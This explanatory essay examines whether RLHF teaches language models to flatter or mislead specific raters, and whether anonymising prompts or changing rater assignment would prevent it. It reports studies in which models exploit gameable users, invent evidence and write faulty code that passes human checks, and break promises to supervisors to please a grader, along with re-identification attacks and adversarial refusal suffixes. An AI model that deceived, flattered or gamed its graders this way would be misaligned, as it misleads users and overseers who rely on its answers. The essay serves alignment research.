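When both kinds of user began with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. If it kept those rates in a pool with 2% gameable users, about 93% of its harmful conversations would be with users who weren't gameable, and it would usually earn more reward by staying honest. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users. The 2%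 result therefore depends on a cue that almost settles which users are gameable, and the experiments with subtler cues all used a pool in which half the users were gameable.

### Cues in the writing itself

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, extended the experiment to 11 open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Half the simulated users were gameable. In two of the three settings, the model had to recognise them by their writing. Gameable users asking for advice wrote as if they wanted validation, and those asking about politics sounded firmly attached to their views. A second model rated how harmful or politically flattering each answer was, and the researchers compared the ratings for gameable and non-gameable users.

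Larger models treated the two groups more differently in both of these settings, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.72 between model size and the largest gap. In the therapy setting, which still stated the user's character outright, the correlation was −0.84. The researchers then made the advice setting more like the therapy setting in stages, first calling the chatbot a therapist, then adding character descriptions, and finally removing the difference in writing style. The correlations came close to those in the therapy setting only after the last change.

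Their explanation is that larger models respond more cautiously when told that someone is vulnerable, but are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. If so, tests with explicit descriptions could make a capable model look safer than it would be with raters whose traits it must infer from their writing. The styles were probably easier to detect than real ones, though, because a language model had rewritten some messages to make the styles more distinct. A validation-seeking message also shows what its writer wants to hear this time, which may be a poor guide to how that person rates other answers.

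Training can leave a model dishonest even when the cues are too weak for it to tell users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Predictions of what a user wanted, based on the opening message, were only 63% accurate, averaged across the groups. The team varied the share of users seeking validation from 0 to 50% and tested each trained model on 1,000 forum posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly. Forum readers had judged half of these people to be at fault.

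For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared 3 to 4 points more of the people who were at fault. It still cleared people who were not at fault more often than those who were, so it could distinguish good conduct from bad about as well as before. But it had become more likely to tell anyone that they were in the right. Asking for honesty gave almost no protection, since the rise was 11 points for posts that asked for it and 13 points for posts that didn't.

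When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model learned to treat users differently depending on that goal. It cleared at least 96% of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most of the others. In the one run where a meaningless tag identified the type of user, the model did not learn to do this. That seems to conflict with the red and blue result from Williams's team, but Zhang and colleagues leave the question open because the run had also settled into a different pattern of rewards.

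The reward rule helps explain why a model might flatter everyone. Suppose careful raters approved mild flattery 78% of the time, only two points less than honest answers. The threshold would fall to 0.02 / 0.52, or about 4%. Since a tenth of the pool is lenient, flattering everyone would now earn 0.792, compared with 0.76 for honesty. General flattery can be the best strategy for a model that can't identify the lenient raters, as long as the other raters penalize it only slightly. In Zhang's experiment, the model also seldom produced answers that challenged the user, so training had few chances to reward them.

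### What paid raters would have to reveal

Williams and colleagues think that much of their argument also applies to paid annotators, who miss things and have biases. But they concede that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't target that person's peculiarities and can learn only tricks that work on average across the pool. Their main exception is an annotator who converses with the model, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Carroll makes the same distinction in the talk, saying that information about a particular annotator reveals that person's weaknesses to the model, but that weaknesses everyone shares can't be hidden from it.

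That reply fits InstructGPT well, since customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors graded the answers. It is less convincing if a company divides the grading among teams by subject, because a model could then learn to suit each team's preferences even though the graders wrote none of the text.

For training to produce tailoring to particular raters, five things have to be true together:

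1. Something the model reads before answering is connected with the rater.
2. Raters disagree about which answer is better. Someone who is merely generous, and approves every kind of answer more often, gives the model no reason to change its answer.
3. The text is informative enough to push the probability past the threshold for flattery.
4. The model sometimes produces the tailored answer unprompted, because this kind of training can strengthen only answers that the model already gives.
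5. The reward reflects the difference between raters.

Safety training can keep a model from learning to tailor its answers by making tailored answers rare. Eshuijs's team trained two models with about 7 billion weights and no prior safety training. In the therapy setting, these models learned to exploit gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models with about 7 billion weights showed little or no exploitation. This protection is probably weaker for ordinary flattery than for encouraging drug use, since safety-trained models already flatter people quite often.

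The reward is a more serious obstacle in standard RLHF, where the score comes from a reward model trained on all raters' choices. If that reward model can't distinguish careful raters from lenient ones, it predicts 76% approval for the honest answer and 36% for the flattering one, whoever wrote the prompt. An assistant that could recognise lenient raters would not get a higher reward for flattering them. Tailoring answers to raters increases the reward only to the extent that the reward model has also learned how raters' writing relates to their preferences.

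A reward model might learn to treat particular raters differently in a small pool like Anthropic's, since even BERT could recognise prolific crowdworkers. This would be much harder in a pool of thousands who each rate a few answers. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users avoid this difficulty only if the developer uses each person's click directly as the reward for that person's conversation, as in the simulations by Williams's team.

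### Real people, misled in general

The best experiment with human evaluators found that training can make a model better at misleading people even when it has no information about who they are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to check each program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

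The team used three rewards. Two were reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Arena. The third, for the programs, was whether the code passed two simple tests.

| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
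| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so they weren't simply making less effort. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than this kind of training in general.

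The programming result shows that a model can adapt to its raters as a group. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they designed the reward to imitate this. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators devised, although it had never seen those tests. Its code was also harder to read, which made people rely on their tests even more. The model did not need to recognise any individual evaluator to exploit how programmers like these tend to check code.

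The model was not tailoring its answers to individual evaluators. It read nothing they had written before it answered, and the error rate rose for most of them, as one would expect from a shared weakness.

Training on real users' reactions has also produced general effects. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) rewarded a chatbot for answers likely to earn a "Love" reaction. When the researchers gave this reward heavy weight, the model overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Likewise, OpenAI described the GPT-4o update it withdrew as too flattering overall and gave no evidence that the update treated susceptible users differently.

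No published study appears to show that training on ratings taught a model to treat particular real raters differently. The studies that found such targeting used simulated users, while those with real people found that models had learned to please or mislead people in general. PRISM-X used a learned code for each participant, which removed the need to recognise anyone, but the codes helped very little. This is a reason to doubt that a model would gain much by targeting ordinary raters individually. However, each participant had rated only a few conversations, so a model might learn more from professional raters who supply many ratings.

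### Models that side with the grader

To tailor answers to its rater, a model must act on what it believes the rater wants, even when someone else wants something different. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when the rater is an automated grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

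The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy of the model read that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, while another copy read the reverse. If both copies wrote in the style they believed the grader liked, the grader's wishes influenced them more than the users' wishes did. The copies could not have been imitating an example, because the documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model obeying anyone.

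Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 favored the grader more strongly than earlier versions did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The versions differed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership and involved no grader. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence specifically, rather than the model's sensitivity to instructions in general.

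A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a programming task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
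| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission of defeat, and then broke its promise. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify official reports. Training that rewards cheating can also strengthen the tendency. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 points after another group's training taught the model to tamper with its tests.

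These results come from a single training run of one model family, and the invented documents may have changed more about the model than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. The comparison between versions is more reliable than any one percentage, because each version was given the same documents.

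Newer models may also represent graders without being prompted to. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it score well.

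The grader in all these cases is automated, and in the o3 experiments the model learned the grader's preferences from documents written for that purpose. To tailor its answers to a human rater, a model would have to infer the rater's preferences from a few lines of prompt or remember them from training on that person's earlier ratings.

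## Would anonymising or paraphrasing the text hide the rater?

A developer could try to hide raters from a model by rewriting each prompt before the model reads it. The rewriting would have to remove whatever reveals the writer but keep whatever the model needs to answer. These are often the same words, and rewriting methods differ mainly in how many of them they remove.

### One prompt, three rewrites

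Suppose a rater types this invented prompt above a list of household expenses:

> hi!! im a night nurse in leeds, my lad starts reception in sept 😊 can u check this budget? cant go over £1,400 a month

A deletion tool replaces places and dates with labels:

> hi!! im a night nurse in [PLACE], my lad starts reception in [DATE] 😊 can u check this budget? cant go over £1,400 a month

A paraphraser changes the wording and keeps the facts:

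> Hello. I work nights as a nurse in Leeds, and my son starts reception in September. Could you check this budget? We need to stay under £1,400 a month.

A full rewrite drops or generalises anything that helps someone guess who is asking:

> Please check this monthly household budget. The total must not exceed 1,400.

| Clue to the writer | Deletion | Paraphrase | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
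| Lives in Leeds | Gone | Survives | Gone |
| Works nights as a nurse | Survives | Survives | Gone |
| Has a son of about four | Survives | Survives | Gone |
| Lives in Britain | Survives | Survives | Gone |
| Emoji and missing apostrophes | Survive | Gone | Gone |
| Has a tight budget | Survives | Survives | Survives |

The paraphrase removes the emoji, the small edit that most often changed a model's estimate of the writer's sex in the earlier probe tests. But it keeps "nurse", which may push the estimate the same way. The full rewrite hides much more, though a single line in the list of expenses, such as a nurse's registration fee, could still reveal the job. The full rewrite also makes the answer worse. A helpful reply to the original might point out that childcare costs usually fall when a child starts school, but the full rewrite leaves out the detail that would prompt this advice.

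### Deleting names and places

Deletion tools use named-entity recognition to find names, places, dates, email addresses and similar items, then mask them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft's Azure tool on 426 real Reddit profiles of up to about 700 words each. GPT-4 guessed the same eight kinds of personal fact as in the team's earlier Reddit study. It was right 86.7% of the time on the original text and 66.3% of the time after deletion.

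Masking damaged the text a lot for that modest gain. Fifty volunteers rated samples of the masked text on scales from 0 to 1, giving it an average of 0.38 for readability and 0.47 for preserving the meaning. They considered only 37% of it usable in an online conversation.

Deletion fails mainly because many clues aren't names. Staab and colleagues give the example of someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals the city without naming it. Lermen and colleagues' agent also identified most of its Hacker News users after names and links had been removed.

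### Paraphrasing

A paraphraser rewrites every sentence but is meant to preserve its meaning. Back-translation, a variant that translates a text into another language and back, is also meant to keep the facts intact. When Staab and colleagues tried Dipper, a paraphrasing model, it barely reduced GPT-4's accuracy at guessing personal facts and considerably damaged the text.

Paraphrasing works better against a model that is trying to name the author. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make the style of a text less identifiable while preserving its content and meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, and the team averaged the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5.5 or Argon then named the right author. Where the table gives a range, it covers both models.

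| Text | Model naming the author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private conference reviews | Both | 41% | 15–16% |
| Public journal reviews | Both | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |
| Short stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |

The private reviews are the most encouraging case for raters, because their writers were judging other people's work. But six people wrote all of them, and an author's own research or fiction probably contains more distinctive content than a review does. Well-known writers also remained easy to recognise. For 34 stories by writers it rated as very familiar, Opus 5.5 named the author in 32 cases before paraphrasing and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The team didn't run this test with Claude Fable 5.2, its best identifier, so the figures may overstate the protection.

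Reviewers are much harder to identify when an AI seems to have written the review than when it only paraphrased it. The models named the right reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the public reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Paraphrasing a finished review would preserve the reviewer's ideas, but reviewers who let a model do the writing may have supplied few of their own. They may also be less well known.

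### Why a change of style may hide so little

Let A be the author, X the original text and Y a rewrite. If the rewriter used nothing but X, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; X),

where I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about the author. Such a rewrite therefore can't add information about the rater. It can make an existing clue easier to notice, for instance by putting dialect into plain English. The inequality also no longer holds if the rewriter consults the rater's profile or earlier messages.

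It sets no minimum on how much information the rewrite removes. Treating the text as content C plus style S gives

I(A; X) = I(A; C) + I(A; S | C).

A perfect paraphrase keeps the content, C, and writes it in a style that depends only on C. It removes only the last term, what the style adds for a reader who already knows the content, and that can be very little. In the blog study by Argamon and colleagues, a perfect paraphrase would have lowered the profiler's accuracy on sex and age by only one or two percentage points, because content alone predicted them nearly as well as content and style together.

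Bloggers write about their own lives, though. The content of a request to fix a spreadsheet reveals less about the writer, so more of what a model can learn about them may come from style.

### Rewriting against a model that keeps guessing

Staab and colleagues get better results by using one model to find what another should remove. The first model infers whatever personal facts it can from the text and explains each inference. The second uses those explanations to change the relevant words. The first then tries again on the new version without seeing the old one, and the two repeat this until the first can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

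With GPT-4 as both guesser and rewriter, accuracy on the Reddit profiles fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without a guesser's feedback, accuracy was about ten points higher after five rounds. Volunteers rated samples from the first three rounds at 0.89 for readability and considered 93% of them usable. The score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

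Most of the information that survived was broad. After three rounds of rewriting, GPT-4 could still name the right country 46% of the time, but the right city only 1% of the time. Some of its correct guesses relied on little more than stereotypes. In one kind of case, the rewriter had removed every direct sign that the author was a woman, but couldn't remove the topic, which lipstick to wear, without removing the whole comment. GPT-4 guessed correctly from the topic.

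The 41.6% figure was measured with GPT-4 as the final guesser. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model, or one with more background knowledge, might find clues that GPT-4 missed. Cost is a smaller problem, at under 3.5 cents per comment for each round. The later *GRASP* (2026) aims for strong protection with minimal loss of meaning and fluency. It trains a small language model to do the guessing and rewriting and to check the quality of the result, which could let a developer avoid sending raters' prompts to another company.

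### When people do the rewriting

Raters could also disguise their own prompts, but people seem to be bad at this. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 Americans four short comments each from SynthPAI, a collection of comments by invented Reddit users. Participants first judged which personal facts a model could infer. They recognised the inferable fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer the fact.

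| Who or what rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, replacing personal details with labels | 24% |
| Rescriber, replacing them with vaguer words | 12% |

Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in prompts, was scored only on the 78% of comments in which it found any, so its success rate across all comments was even lower. ChatGPT had the same simple instructions as the participants, and better instructions might have helped it.

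The failures were often small oversights. One comment mentioned the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of the Munich Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace", but the model could still infer Munich from the rest of the story. A participant hid the location by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch to a man, and by dropping "ornate". In another case, Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", and the model still guessed that the writer was married.

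Wang and colleagues also sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least successful. It blocked the inference in 37% of cases, compared with 58% to 71% for deleting details, generalising, adding ambiguity or inventing false clues. These rates are too high because the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites. Adjusting for the real success rate of 28% gives roughly 18% for paraphrasing and 35% to 49% for the other strategies.

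Real raters would have a harder task in one respect, because nobody would tell them which fact their prompt revealed. But they know their own lives, so they might notice clues that these participants missed in a stranger's comment.

### Adding calibrated randomness

Differential privacy is the only method here that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a random rewriting procedure that could have produced almost the same output from a different input. In its strictest form for text, the probability of any rewrite y must satisfy

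P(y | x) ≤ e^ε · P(y | x′)

for every pair of original texts x and x′. The number ε, called the privacy budget, controls the amount of randomness. A budget of 0 makes the output independent of the input, so the rewrite is perfectly private and useless.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the guarantee means that reading the rewrite can't multiply the odds between any two kinds of rater by more than e^ε. In the earlier example, flattery was worthwhile only if the text was more than nine times as likely to come from a lenient rater. A total budget of ε = 2.2 would rule that out, since e^2.2 is about 9. But the budgets for each token add up, so a total of 2.2 spread over 62 tokens, the median prompt length in InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning step, leaves about 0.035 per token.

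Practical systems use budgets hundreds or thousands of times larger. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested one called DP-MLM, which uses a language model to choose randomised replacements for words. The paper compared it with other methods on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews with professionals, chosen because an earlier attack had traced each to a particular person or small group. Three models with web search tried to identify the interviewees from the rewritten transcripts. To measure how much useful information the rewriting had lost, another model checked how much could still be recovered about the connections between interviewees' backgrounds and their statements.

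| Method | Transcripts re-identified, of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (Presidio, another Microsoft tool) | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated guessing | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| DP-MLM, budget of 140 per token | 4–10 | 59% |
| DP-MLM, budget of 10 per token | 0 | 0% |

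At a privacy budget of 10 per token, DP-MLM had already destroyed all the information the test measured, but the formal guarantee was still extremely weak because it allowed a single token to change the odds by a factor of 22,000. At 140, the guarantee is meaningless in practice, and the protection comes from the ordinary effects of replacing words. A rater's prompt would become gibberish if it were rewritten under a budget small enough to give a useful guarantee.

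AURA, the method that Li and colleagues propose, starts with a model that searches the web to find which details in the transcript could identify the speaker. A guessing loop like Staab's then marks the risky passages, and AURA replaces only those, trying several wordings and keeping the one that reveals least about the speaker. Variants of AURA that looked only for the usual eight facts, such as age and occupation, left 3 to 14 people identifiable, so it matters a good deal which details the guesser looks for. The detailed instructions for a single rewrite probably did worse than the minimal ones because they also specified what to preserve.

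These people were talking to an AI, so their text is closer to what a rater writes than Reddit comments are. The attackers had web search, which makes the test harsher than ordinary rating.

In another respect, raters are harder to hide, because a model in training can learn from the rewritten text itself. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) distinguishes static attackers, trained only on ordinary text, from adaptive ones, trained on text rewritten in the same way. A model trained on thousands of rewritten prompts would be in the adaptive attacker's position. If a quirk that survived the rewriting correlated with a certain kind of rating, training could reinforce a response to that quirk.

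Language models can also try to undo the randomness. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) describes an attack in which a model sees examples of original and randomised text, then reconstructs other originals. The guarantee still holds, because it survives any later processing of the output, as *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) explains, but with a large budget it permits a great deal of reconstruction.

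### Making the model refuse to guess

The lowest accuracies come from a method that mostly leaves the text unchanged. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two defences, only one of which removes information.

TRACE refines the guessing loop. It lists the words that contribute most to a guess, using a small Llama model's attention scores, which indicate how heavily the model weighs each word. The rewriter gets this list along with the guesser's step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4o as both rewriter and final guesser, TRACE cut guessing accuracy on SynthPAI from 71% to 34%, while Staab's loop cut it to 42%. On a second set of invented comments, the two methods performed about equally. A model judge scored TRACE's text at 81 to 87 out of 100 for usefulness, slightly below the 88 to 92 for Staab's.

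Specific facts were again the easiest to hide. TRACE cut Llama 2's accuracy in guessing location from 74% to 7% and occupation from 51% to 17%, but income only from 51% to 41%. Its accuracy on sex fell from 79% to 53%, which would be close to chance if the sample had similar numbers of men and women.

The second defence, RPS, adds a short string of odd text to the end of a comment. A program repeatedly changes the string at random, keeping changes that make a model more likely to begin its answer with "I" and then a word such as "cannot". With only the string added, Llama 2 7B's accuracy fell from 54% to 2%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 57% to zero. However, the comments still contained all the clues, and when GPT-4o first removed suspicious text from them, accuracy recovered to 24% and 34% respectively.

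RPS would do almost nothing to hide raters, because it stops a model from answering a question about the writer, and nobody asks that question during rating. A model can also make a guess about the writer and refuse to state it, as Llama 2 did in the dashboard study. The RPS string might also interfere with the answer the rater wants.

### What rewriting would do to the ratings

None of these studies rewrote raters' prompts and then measured the effect on ratings or training, so we can only estimate the likely drawbacks from reasoning and indirect evidence.

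The main problem is that the model answers one text while the rater judges against another. If the nurse compares two replies to the fully rewritten prompt, both will have missed the boy starting school. Because they share this disadvantage, comparing them cancels some of the error. But if one reply happens to mention childcare, the nurse may well prefer it. Training would then reward the model for guessing what the rewriter had removed, which is the opposite of what the developer wanted.

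Other paraphrasing errors would only add noise. In Li and colleagues' study, people judged 87% of the rewritten passages they checked to be faithful to the original. If rewritten prompts were faithful equally often, and raters chose at random when they weren't, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would fall to about 69.7%. That drop is as large as the loss in accuracy Ouyang and colleagues found when they tested reward models on contractors whose judgments hadn't been used in training. Paraphrasing would therefore add about as much error as developers might hope to remove by hiding differences between raters.

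Showing the rater the rewritten prompt would fix the mismatch, but the rater would then be judging a question nobody asked. Long conversations are also awkward to rewrite. If the rater complains that the model's reply left out Leeds, the rewriter has to decide whether to delete Leeds from the complaint.

Rewriting can also remove things the model should respond to. A child's phrasing is a cue to explain simply, a learner's English is a cue to avoid idioms, and an obvious beginner's mistake shows where to start. If a paraphraser turns all three into fluent adult prose, the raters who wrote those prompts will get answers suited to somebody else and rate them lower. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes suppressing only the personal evidence that a request doesn't need. That would keep the nurse's £1,400 limit and probably drop Leeds, but it is hard to say in advance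 whether her night shifts matter to the budget.

Zhou and colleagues found that better-written requests get slightly better replies, so polishing prompts might help a little. But users will keep writing messy prompts after release, and a model trained only on polished ones would have less practice with them.

Paraphrasing might remove one type of cue, a wish for approval, with little loss of meaning. In simulations by Eshuijs and colleagues, models learned to exploit users who wrote as if they wanted validation. A paraphraser could change "i was right to walk out, wasnt i??" to "Was it reasonable to walk out?", which asks the same thing with less pressure to agree. The anonymisers above mostly target facts such as age and location, and none of the tests measured whether they hide a wish for approval. Paraphrasing can still remove useful information, because a person who writes like that may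 be upset, and a good answer would take that into account.

### Many prompts from one rater

Small clues to identity add up when the same person writes many prompts. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on unmodified Reddit comments. The true author was among a program's top eight guesses 2% of the time when it had one comment to work from, and 93% of the time when it had 16.

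Rewriting each text separately may not hide the rater, because a trace too faint to identify them from one text can recur in others. If each rewritten prompt raised the odds of the correct rater by only 5%, and the traces were independent, fifty prompts would multiply those odds by more than 11. Real traces overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but some crowdworkers write far more than fifty prompts.

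Ma and colleagues therefore choose the rewrites of a person's texts as a set. Their program generates several versions of each text and discards the half closest in style to the original. From the rest, it picks versions that make two batches of one person's writing look less like each other and more like other people's. They report that as the batches grew, up to 16 texts each, this made accounts harder to link than earlier methods did, while preserving meaning and sentiment. The method requires all the texts at once, grouped by author, so it suits a finished dataset much better than a live conversation with a rater.

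Paraphrasing each prompt would leave some of a rater's habits intact, such as their choice of subjects. Anyone with the rating logs could compare all of a rater's prompts side by side, but a model in training would have to learn gradually which of these habits go with which ratings.

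## What could protect ratings without rewriting anyone's words?

A developer can also keep the prompt as written and change who rates the answer, what else the model reads, or what the model can do with a guess about the writer.

### Let somebody else rate

Suppose one person writes the prompt and the company picks the rater at random from the whole pool. In the earlier example, 10% of raters were lenient, and flattery got higher ratings on average than honesty only when the rater was more likely than not to be lenient. Because the writer is no longer the rater, that probability stays at 10% whatever the prompt contains. Honest answers therefore get higher ratings on average, even if the writer is obviously lenient.

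The separation needn't be complete. If a share s of answers go back to their writers for rating, and the model is certain that a writer is lenient, the probability of a lenient rater is

q = s + 0.1 × (1 − s),

which stays below one half until s reaches about 44%. With these invented numbers, writers could rate two in five of their own answers without making targeted flattery worthwhile, as long as the model couldn't tell which two. A milder form of flattery, which careful raters barely penalise, would leave much less room.

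The choice of rater has to be random with respect to the text, which rules out dividing the grading among teams by subject. Some matching of raters to texts is unavoidable, since raters must at least be able to read the language a text is written in.

Random assignment doesn't protect against a weakness that all raters share, such as a taste for flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations. But the people in the live conversations were rating answers addressed to them, and flattery might influence an outsider less.

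*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough comparison of how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. For unfounded claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23 points in votes from Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts. It was −2 points in Community Alignment, a dataset whose raters were given some of their opening prompts (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). But it was only 3 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also wrote their own messages, so authorship can't be the whole explanation.

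An automated grader is the extreme case of a shared weakness, because the same grader scores every answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 attractive-sounding values that they expected to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they then trained one small Llama model on the rubric and another on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. The models trained on the original rubrics wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values.

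### What the writer knew

Separating the two roles loses the judgement of the person who knew what they wanted. The best measurement of that loss comes from web search. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries from paid assessors' own search histories. They showed assessors two sets of ten results for a query, one constructed to be better on average. Each query went to its owner and five other people, and the researchers told nobody whose query it was.

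Owners picked the better set more reliably. In one experiment, 24 owners would have been enough to establish which set was better, compared with 43 strangers. Another experiment would have needed 60 raters from either group. Across the five experiments, using owners reduced the number of raters needed by between 0% and 44%. Owners may have remembered Google's original results, but the reduction was still 21% in an experiment designed to rule this out. Chouldechova and Mease cite earlier work by Voorhees, who found that authorship made no substantial difference to which search systems came out ahead.

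The loss may be greater for personal conversations. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers chat with a model and rate the conversation. Three outsiders then rated 96 of the conversations as if they had been the user. The outsiders' average rating correlated with the user's own preference at 0.35 for conversations about a factual topic, but at only 0.14 for those about an emotional experience. Part of this is noise, because the outsiders also agreed poorly with one another.

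One possible compromise comes from search evaluation. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas and Craswell, 2023) describes using a small set of careful judgements from real searchers to choose a model and instructions that agreed with them, then having the model label results in bulk. Chatbot developers could similarly use writers' judgements to calibrate the grader, without those judgements directly rewarding any particular answer. The labels varied unpredictably when the researchers paraphrased the instructions, so developers would still need the careful judgements as a check.

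### Several raters, and a limit on each

If one rater's judgement is noisy, a company can average several. The reliability of an average of k raters is

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁),

where R₁ is the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from the conversations themselves. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, asked crowdworkers to judge 200 conversations about films. For accuracy and satisfaction, reliability was 0.30 with one rater and 0.69 with about five. For how human the recommender seemed, it rose only from 0.12 to 0.41, and by the formula it would take about 16 raters to reach 0.69.

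Müller and colleagues also found that some raters were consistently stricter than others. That matters less when raters choose between two answers, since a strict rater is strict with both.

Averaging also gives the writer's vote less weight. If the writer is one of three raters, s is a third, below the 44% limit in the example. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) combines pooling with separation. Its coding and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, an existing collection of conversations, and three to five new annotators judged each pair of answers. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most. This removes careless votes, but if only one annotator in five notices a false citation, that annotator's vote will probably be removed too.

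Capping each rater's share of the data addresses a different problem, that a reward model can learn one person's habits. Zhang and colleagues used 3,603 annotators for Community Alignment, and none contributed more than 249 conversations, probably far fewer than Anthropic's most active crowdworkers did. A cap would exclude good ratings if the most prolific raters are also the best ones. It also won't stop a reward model from learning a pattern that thousands of people share, such as a link between anxious phrasing and a preference for reassurance.

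### Keep the rater's details out of the prompt

Some clues to the rater, such as stored memories, account names and user profiles, come from the developer's own software. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 3,298 messages to test the effect of a profile, each message written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the message.

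Leaving profiles out of rating sessions is probably the easiest protection. The protection is partial, because long conversations that revealed a persona also raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even without a profile. It is also awkward for a company whose product uses memory, since the model has to be trained with some profiles. Such a company could use invented profiles and have people unconnected to them rate the answers.

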